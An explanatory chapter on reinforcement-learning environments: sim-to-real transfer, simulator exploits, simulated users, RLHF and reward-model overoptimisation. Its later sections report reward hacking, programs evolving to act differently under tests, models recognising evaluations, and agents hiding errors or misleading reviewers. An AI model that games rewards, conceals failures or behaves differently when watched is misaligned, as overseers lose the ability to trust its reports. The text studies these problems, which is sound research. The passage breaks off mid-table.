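In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary solving program chose the sequence of turns, so the agent only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The agent trained entirely in the physics engine MuJoCo, on a simulated cube made of 26 pieces.

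The researchers added three rewards to the physics. The agent got a reward for moving closer to its current goal, such as a quarter-turn of the top face. It also got 5 for reaching the goal and lost 20 for dropping the cube. An agent that reached three goals and then dropped the cube would get 15 − 20 = −5, plus whatever it had earned for moving closer.

Over several months, the agent accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. No physical hand could have provided that much, but the simulated hand differed slightly from the real one. When the researchers sent both hands the same commands, the joints moved in visibly different ways. Engineers call this kind of mismatch the *sim-to-real gap*. The researchers narrowed it by modelling the hand's tendons better and fitting the simulation to recordings of the real hand, but they could not close it.

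The gap was largest in the vision system, a separate network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from three camera images. Trained on simulated images without random variation, this network had an average orientation error of 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. A random guess would be off by about 127° on average, so the network did no better than chance on real images.

### Varying the simulator at random

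The remedy is to train on many different simulators instead of one. Varying the lighting, the camera positions, and the colours and textures of objects in the simulated images raised the network's error on those images to 6.5° but lowered its error on real ones to 7.8°.

This technique, *domain randomization*, works for control as well as vision. Let $\lambda$ stand for a simulator's settings, such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube. Instead of looking for the true settings, the designers draw new ones from a distribution $P$ for each episode, and train the agent to maximise its average return over all of them:

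$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left( J_\lambda(\theta) \right)$$

The agent does not observe $\lambda$, so the settings are a hidden part of the state. The agent can either find movements that work for most settings or infer the current settings from the effects of its movements. The robot hand's policy had a memory, so it could infer the settings, and several tests suggest that it did. In simulation, the agent took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. It slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. Another network could predict from that memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

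Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how widely to vary each setting, which designers otherwise have to make themselves. Their program starts each setting at a single value based on measurements of the real robot. It then repeatedly fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and counts how many goals the agent reaches. If the average count is high enough, the program moves that edge outwards, and if it is too low, the program moves it back in. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although its true value is about 9.8.

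The researchers compared methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a plain block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| How the researchers set the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
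| Automatically, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two agents performed about equally well in the simulator, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their simulator scores. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials. Manually set ranges had worked better in an earlier project, but the team had since changed both the robot and the simulator without retuning the ranges.

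Randomization made transfer possible but not reliable. The best agent completed a full sequence of 26 face turns in two of ten trials when sensors in the Rubik's cube measured the angles of its faces, and in none when the agent relied on cameras alone.

Another remedy uses data from the robot to correct the simulator. He, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a humanoid robot's controller in simulation, ran it on the real robot and recorded the robot's movements. They then trained a second network to adjust the simulated robot's actions so that its movements matched the recordings, and continued training the controller in the corrected simulator. This method reduces the differences that matter between the simulator and one particular robot, whereas randomization prepares the agent for a range of possible robots. It requires a controller that is already good enough to run on the real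 robot.

### Learners that exploit a simulator's errors

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns a high reward, so an agent will tend to find mistakes in a simulator that make a high reward easy to get, even if it would rarely come across them by accident.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidates and keep the ones that score best. These algorithms don't use a policy gradient, but like reinforcement learning, they need an environment and a score.

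In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using *Euler's method*, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The resulting errors were small for ordinary movements but could build up in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that sent them through the water at impossible speeds.

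A weight bouncing on a spring shows where such energy comes from. Suppose the weight has mass 1, position $x$ and speed $v$, and that $\omega$ measures how fast it bounces. With a time step of $h$, Euler's method gives

$$x' = x + hv \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which should stay constant. Putting in the new values gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

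so every step multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$. With $h = 0.01$ seconds and a slow bounce of $\omega = 1$, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. With a fast bounce of $\omega = 20$, it grows about fiftyfold. A simulator can therefore look accurate when its designers test it with ordinary movements and still offer a large reward for extraordinary ones.

In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt wanted to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers scored better when they put less force on the aircraft and pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. These controllers were creating forces so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator recorded as a perfectly gentle landing.

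The scoring rules in these two cases were reasonable, since a good swimmer does move fast and a good landing does involve low forces. The errors were in the transitions, and even a perfect scoring rule can't correct for a simulator that miscalculates what happened.

Random variation may help against some exploits. A twitch tuned to one time step, for example, might stop working if the time step changed from episode to episode. But varying the weight of the aircraft would not fix an overflow that occurs at any weight. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers usually fixed such errors once they found them, and that Sims's creatures then evolved realistic ways of moving.

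### Copies of software and websites

Companies that want agents to book flights, file expense reports or update customer records usually train them on copies of the software. An agent that learns by trial and error on a real shopping website may place orders or delete records, and the developer can't reset the site after each attempt. Some site owners also object to AI agents. Amazon has blocked most of them and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

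Copying software avoids some problems of physics engines, because a program can reproduce another program's behaviour exactly. But the builder seldom has the original code, and many details of a website are easy to leave out. Resetting a copy also takes care. As AI Engineer points out, if the builder restores the files but leaves an old process running, that process can change the files again during the next attempt.

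Barber and Denain asked their interviewees what these environments cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which they also cite, put ordinary website copies at about $20,000 each. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complicated software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

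The tasks can easily cost more than the copy of the website they run on. Suppose a developer buys a copy for $20,000 and 200 tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $220,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for every task they train on, which would add $480,000. The copy would then account for about 3% of the total. A cheap task with a bad grader can therefore waste computing time worth more than the task.

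One researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to use copies of websites, but that people often have an AI model write a buggy one that is useless for training. If a copied booking site ignored the year when someone entered a date, for example, an agent trained on it would not learn to check the year, and might learn workarounds that fail on the real site.

A copy can also be too reliable. If real pages sometimes load slowly or show old data, the agent has to learn how to recover. AI Engineer warns that an environment that quietly restarts when these problems occur removes them from training.

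The interviewees still ranked resistance to reward hacking above everything else. One explained that a high reward has to mean the agent solved the task. If it doesn't, more training makes the exploit more common, however realistic the website is. The agent then learns the wrong behavior, rather than just failing to learn something, as usually happens when details are missing. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing, which helps explain why builders find it hard to produce more tasks without losing quality.

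### Environments written by a language model

A neural network can also produce the transitions. MuZero uses one only to plan its moves. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which a language model replaces the environment during training.

Suppose the agent's task is to buy a red kettle for under $40, and its latest action is to click on a search result. DreamGym gives the language model the task, the action, the episode's history so far, and a few similar transitions from a store of past examples. The model first reasons in writing about what the click would do. It then writes the next observation, such as a list of items on the product page, and a reward. The reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise.

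DreamGym's model learned from recordings of agents using the original environment. Another language model explained why each action had led to the next state, and DreamGym's model learned to produce both the explanation and the state. Without the explanations, the agent's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.

DreamGym also creates new tasks by generating harder variations of those the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It uses these tasks because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt at a task earns the same reward.

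Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents in the original environments. Besides WebShop, these were ALFWorld, which has simulated household tasks, and WebArena, a set of copied websites. An agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model had the following success rates after training with GRPO:

| Where the agent trained | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
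| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

This agent did best when trained first in DreamGym and then briefly in the original environment. The WebArena result is less impressive than the paper suggests. The text gives success rates above 30%, but the results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym.

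The zero in the table means that the agent took no steps in the original environment, but DreamGym's language model had learned from recordings made there. All three original environments are also simulators themselves, although the paper describes the move to them as a transfer from simulation to reality. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a language model's imitation of a copied website, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do on the live web.

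Chen and colleagues argue that agents don't need perfectly realistic environments, as long as the experience is varied, informative and gets cause and effect right. The results on WebShop support this. The risk is that the same network writes both the transition and the reward. If an agent clicked a "complete order" button that doesn't exist, the language model might describe a confirmation page and then reward the purchase, whereas a copied website would return an error. The experiments don't measure how often this happens, but the success rates in the original environments show that it did not ruin training.

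### Simulated users

Many tasks for language models involve a person, such as a customer who wants to change a flight. Developers often use a second language model to play the customer. Its replies are then part of the environment's transitions, and sometimes it also rates the conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles 165 customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. The people and the simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent.

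To compare their behaviour, the researchers measured features such as politeness and how people reacted to mistakes. If $M$ is how often a feature appears among simulated users and $H$ is how often it appears among people, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, if people thanked the agent in 20% of their messages and a simulator did so in 60%, the score would be $40/80 \times 100 = 50$. The researchers averaged four groups of behavioural scores with two other scores, one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

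The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting, which made the agent's job easier. Simulated ratings were also too generous, and GPT-5.1 overrated conversations by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Neither were four models specially trained to simulate users or write like humans, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

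*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on simulated users might serve these customers worse without its developers noticing.

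The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a part. The researchers had told them what to ask for, so they had no reason to lose interest halfway through. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations in which a Chinese matchmaking service's AI agent talked to parents about finding a partner for their child. The customer paid in 793 of them.

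At several points in each conversation, a language model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then scored the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 too high for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers seldom agreed to buy, but they kept asking about the price when the real ones said they were busy and stopped replying.

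Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient didn't solve the problem. Its replies showed less interest overall, including when it played people who in reality went on to buy. This is a single-author study of one unusual service, and it relies on a language model to score the messages. The pattern held when Chen replaced either the simulator or the scoring model with one from another company.

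Developers can also train simulated users on what real users write. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants looked substantially worse with simulated users trained on real conversations than with the usual cooperative ones.

### How much realism does training need?

An error in a simulator affects what the agent learns only if it changes which actions earn more. In Chen's study, 75% of simulated customers were still considering a purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever a customer is still considering a purchase, and that 60% of customers, simulated or real, are still considering one if the agent asks a friendly question instead. The agent would learn to make the pitch if trained in the simulator, but to ask the question if trained with real customers. If 65% of real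 customers were still considering a purchase after a pitch, the simulator would still be wrong by 10 percentage points, but the agent would learn the right choice.

One can put a limit on the harm. Suppose that for every possible policy, the average return in the simulator is within $\epsilon$ of the average return in reality. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the simulator and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. Then

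$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - \epsilon \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) - \epsilon \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 2\epsilon$$

The middle step holds because no policy does better than $\hat\pi$ in the simulator. So if the simulator is off by at most 0.05, training in it lowers performance by at most 0.1.

It is difficult to make a simulator accurate for every possible policy. Sims's simulator was accurate for ordinary swimming but badly wrong for rapid twitching, and the policy that scored highest in simulation twitched. A designer who checks a simulator against recordings of normal behaviour learns only how accurate it is for normal behaviour. So it helps to watch what the trained agent does in the simulator and to test the agent briefly outside it, even if the simulator has passed every earlier comparison.

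Realism also has less value where the agent can't use it. The robot hand's vision system learned from images with unrealistic colours and lighting, which taught it to ignore both. Luo and colleagues note that agents often overfit to the peculiarities of their training environment, and that even agents with superhuman scores can fail after minor changes. One very realistic simulator may therefore prepare an agent less well than many varied, rough ones.

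### When the agent can recognise a test

If something in the observations distinguishes a simulator from the real world, a policy can behave differently in each. Training rewards only the behaviour in the simulator, so the rewards give no direct evidence of how the policy will behave outside it.

Lehman and colleagues describe an early example in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop small, self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent had. The programs eventually got faster anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, some programs instead used their speed-enhancing abilities only part of the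 time, so they could pass the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the normal environment.

These programs were far too simple to know they were being tested. They came to behave differently in the test because it favoured programs that did.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did far better than chance, although not as well as people. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. Still, a developer who wants to know how a model will act in an office has reason to worry if the simulated office has obviously invented names, an empty calendar and a single suspicious email, because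 the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

### When a test includes the real world

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and believe that an environment is a simulation when part of it is real. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations.

Those organisations' computers were therefore part of the environment, even though the designers had described a closed simulation. A model may also be wrong in thinking it is in a test, even with good evidence, and an action that would be harmless in a simulator can then do damage outside it. To find out what an environment contains, its builders have to check which machines the agent's actions can reach.

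## What changes when the environment is a human reviewer?

Jokes and explanations have no automatic checker and no rules for picking a winner, but people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, so developers use their judgements as rewards. A reviewer takes minutes to judge an answer, while a SAT checker takes a fraction of a second. The reviewer may also score the same answer differently the next day, and can be persuaded by the answer, whereas a SAT checker only tests whether an assignment satisfies the formula.

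### Training an agent with two keys

The most direct method is to have a person give rewards while the agent acts. Knox and Stone (2009) did this with their TAMER system, described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watched an agent play Tetris, or drive a simulated car up a steep hill, and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove.

TAMER fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how the trainer will respond to action $a$ in state $s$, then takes the action with the highest prediction, rather than trying to maximize total approval over a whole game. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. Someone who disapproves of a badly placed Tetris piece is thinking of the trouble it will cause later, so the agent doesn't have to work that out from the final score. If TAMER predicts 0.2 and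 the trainer's key press counts as 1, the error is 0.8 and the prediction moves up. TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to what the car did 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

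Nine people each trained a Tetris agent, with about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, their agents cleared 66 lines on average. A comparable program without a trainer had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched over whole policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

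A few minutes of key presses were enough to train TAMER's model because it was only a weighted sum of a few features. Large neural networks need far more experience. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, generated about 5.3 million answers during training. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need about 266,000 hours, or over 130 years of full-time work.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

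*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train an agent with only a small amount of human judgement. The system runs three processes at once. The agent acts in a simulated robot or an Atari game and trains on predicted rewards. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip or calls it a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions are the agent's rewards.

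The link between choices and rewards is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choice more likely, and the adjustment is almost three times as strong if the person picks clip 2, the less expected choice.

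The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73, so comparisons can't show whether both clips are good or both are bad. This isn't a problem for the policy gradient, which depends only on differences between rewards.

People also sometimes press the wrong button. If two clips' reward totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the clip with the lower total almost no chance of being chosen, so one slip produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which reduces the loss from that slip to about 3.

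Contractors answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well on most simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could overtake any. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so differences between games may be partly luck.

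The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward function existed. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and maximising that part sometimes led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. Comparisons collected later in training let people correct the reward model on behaviour that hadn't existed at the start.

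The Bradley-Terry formula makes the questionable assumption that people compare clips only by the rewards inside them. Someone may prefer a clip that ends with the robot well balanced to one with the same total reward that ends with it about to fall. *SP3O* (2026) cites this objection, which Knox and colleagues raised in 2022, and uses a preference model that also accounts for what is likely to happen after the clip.

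### Is the environment the person or the model of the person?

Language models made this method famous. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the environment that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. The observation is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the reward is the reward model's score. The episode then ends. In the form of the `reset` and `step` calls, it needs only a few lines:

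```python
def reset():
    return random.choice(prompts)            # the observation

def step(prompt, response):
    reward = reward_model(prompt, response)
    return None, reward, True, {}            # the episode is over
```

In this code, a reward model rather than a person receives the agent's responses and returns rewards during training, so the reward model is the environment. It can score millions of responses, run in many copies across many computers, and give the same response the same score every time. It may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would make. Nobody reads most of the responses during this training, so the agent can't influence anyone through those responses.

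If the developer keeps collecting comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, people are part of the environment too. A response affects a reviewer, the reviewer's choice changes the reward model, and the reward model scores later responses. A response the reviewer prefers can therefore raise the rewards for similar responses later, even if the current reward model scores it poorly. User ratings can shorten this path, because the person who reads the response also supplies its reward.

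Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use three symbols to separate these cases. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward used in training, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgement of a reviewer, usually one with limited time, and $R^*$ is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Training increases $R^{\text{train}}$, but it may not increase $R^{\text{human}}$ if the reward model is a poor copy of the reviewer, or $R^*$ if the reviewer is wrong.

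### When the reward model stops being a good guide

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when an agent trains too hard against a reward model that copies human reviewers. This would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of the reviewers and called its scores the *gold* reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on most of them, and then trained language models to score well on the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They called this *overoptimisation*.

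To measure how far training has moved a policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, they used the *KL divergence*:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)} \right)$$

Here $y$ is a response, and the average is over responses from the new policy. A KL of 0 means the policy has not changed. If responses are 200 word fragments long, a KL of 20 is 0.1 per fragment, so the new policy typically gives each fragment it writes a probability about 10% higher than the old policy did.

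With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it gives:

| Distance $d$ | KL | Gold score |
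|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

A developer who stopped at a KL of 20 would get the best result. Continuing to 148 would bring the average gold score back to 0, the same as the starting policy's, and the proxy's scores would not show the decline. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of about 106 and raises the maximum gold score to 3.09.

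Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can still select for the reward model's errors. The gold score followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose that formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

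Random errors alone would explain why the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score, but under ordinary assumptions they wouldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer responses were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

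Penalising the agent for a high KL, a standard precaution, worked much like stopping early in these experiments and didn't raise the gold score the agent could reach at a given KL. More comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance. Fresh comparisons should also help, because they cover the responses the agent now writes. If the coefficients stay constant, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, but Gao and colleagues caution that this can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

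Later work has mostly extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even with *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the formula's exact shape may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for the number of comparisons. A developer would need such a law to work out how many to buy. DeepSeek's experience with reward hacking suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments with artificial reviewers.

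### Would AlphaGo have learned from human opinions?

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a weak form of reinforcement learning. He imagines using it to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People would look at pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. From perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, a reward model would learn to predict their judgments, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scores highly.

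Karpathy gives two reasons why training a Go program on human judgments of board positions would fail. First, people can misjudge a position, so their judgments are a less reliable reward than the result of the game. Second, the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model scored highly by accident. He says the same happens with language models, which may start to answer prompts with "The the the the" because the reward model gives it a high score. Developers can remove such cases by adding them to the training data, but the model finds others. They therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, while AlphaGo, which was trained on game results, could go on improving.

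His argument is right about Go, and the curves from Gao and colleagues support his point about stopping. But AlphaGo would not fail just because a learned model evaluated its positions. AlphaZero also relies on a network's estimate of who is winning, which stays useful because every finished game corrects it. New human comparisons could correct a reward model in a similar way, but they could only bring it closer to people's opinion of a position.

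A reward model is a weak substitute for a result like a win at Go, but most tasks don't come with such a result. Karpathy accepts that human feedback is useful, because it is often much easier to choose the best of several answers than to write one. Many people who couldn't write a good poem about paperclips could pick the best of four. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, likewise says the method exists because people can easily judge many goals that are hard to write as an exact reward, such as a backflip.

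Some critics go further and dismiss human feedback as "just style transfer", meaning that it changes how answers look without adding any new ability. Lambert disagrees and points to how much training after the first stage has advanced, though some of that progress came from training on verifiable rewards rather than human feedback.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. DeepSeek-R1 did this for mathematics and code five months later. His harder examples, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no exact reward. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he later came to doubt reinforcement learning for language models more generally.

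### How people differ from a fixed grader

A reward model that copied the reviewers perfectly would prevent the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured. They note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between what reviewers choose and what they want.

Human reviewers disagree with each other, even about questions that have a right answer. When Wen and colleagues asked programmers to judge whether code was correct, the correlation between two people's judgements was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Other questions, such as how long a reply should be, are matters of preference. Suppose that 60% of reviewers prefer a short reply and 40% a long one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this by giving the short reply a reward that is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. An agent that maximises the reward will then always give the short reply, because any difference, however small,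 makes it the better choice. The 40% who prefer long replies never get one, even though the reward model predicts the 60/40 split correctly.

A person's standards can also drift. Knox and Stone suspected, but didn't test, that trainers expect more as the agent improves, so a move that once earned approval later earns none. Comparisons avoid part of the problem, since a reviewer can still judge which of two attempts is better after their standard for a good one has changed. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the robot tasks.

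These faults mostly add noise, and averaging over more reviewers can remove much of it. Averaging doesn't help when all the reviewers make the same mistake, and an agent can learn to produce outputs that cause that mistake.

### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Gao and colleagues recount an early case from robot experiments in 2017, in which a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned only to appear to grasp it.

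*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyzes cases where a human reviewer sees only part of what an agent does. In its main example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from the log messages on the screen. The agent can hide error messages from the person, so when the log shows no errors, the person has to guess whether none occurred or the agent hid them.

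Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true return of a sequence of states $\vec s$, and $\vec o$ what the person sees of it. The person's belief $B(\vec s\,' \mid \vec o)$ gives the probability that $\vec s\,'$ is what really happened. Their judgement then depends on

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

which is the average return of everything that might lie behind the log. Standard training on human feedback learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$.

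Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will run into trouble later. A reviewer who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error values it at $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for hiding the error than for showing it, even though hiding it is worse for the user. A reviewer who thought the chance of a hidden error was above five in six would remove this incentive, but would also distrust honest clean logs.

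Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy appears to do better than it really does. The opposite fault, *overjustification*, is when an agent gives up real performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. They prove that if a given state always looks the same to the reviewer, and training on $G_{\text{obs}}$ leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of the two faults. The theorem assumes that reviewers weigh their beliefs sensibly, and it doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

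A developer who knew what reviewers believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that, with this correction, the comparisons are sometimes enough to recover the true return, and the correction improved results in small experiments. In other cases, two very different goals would lead reviewers to make exactly the same choices, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the goals. Showing reviewers more of what happened is a simpler fix when they have time to read it.

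### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen and colleagues tested the problem on real people. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Both kinds of task have known right answers, so the researchers could check people's judgements against them.

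For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task and the other on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they used a rule that imitated human reviewers. In a pilot study, reviewers had typically tried a couple of simple tests, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

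Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the reading task, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They were paid more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed, but the judgements did:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
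|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
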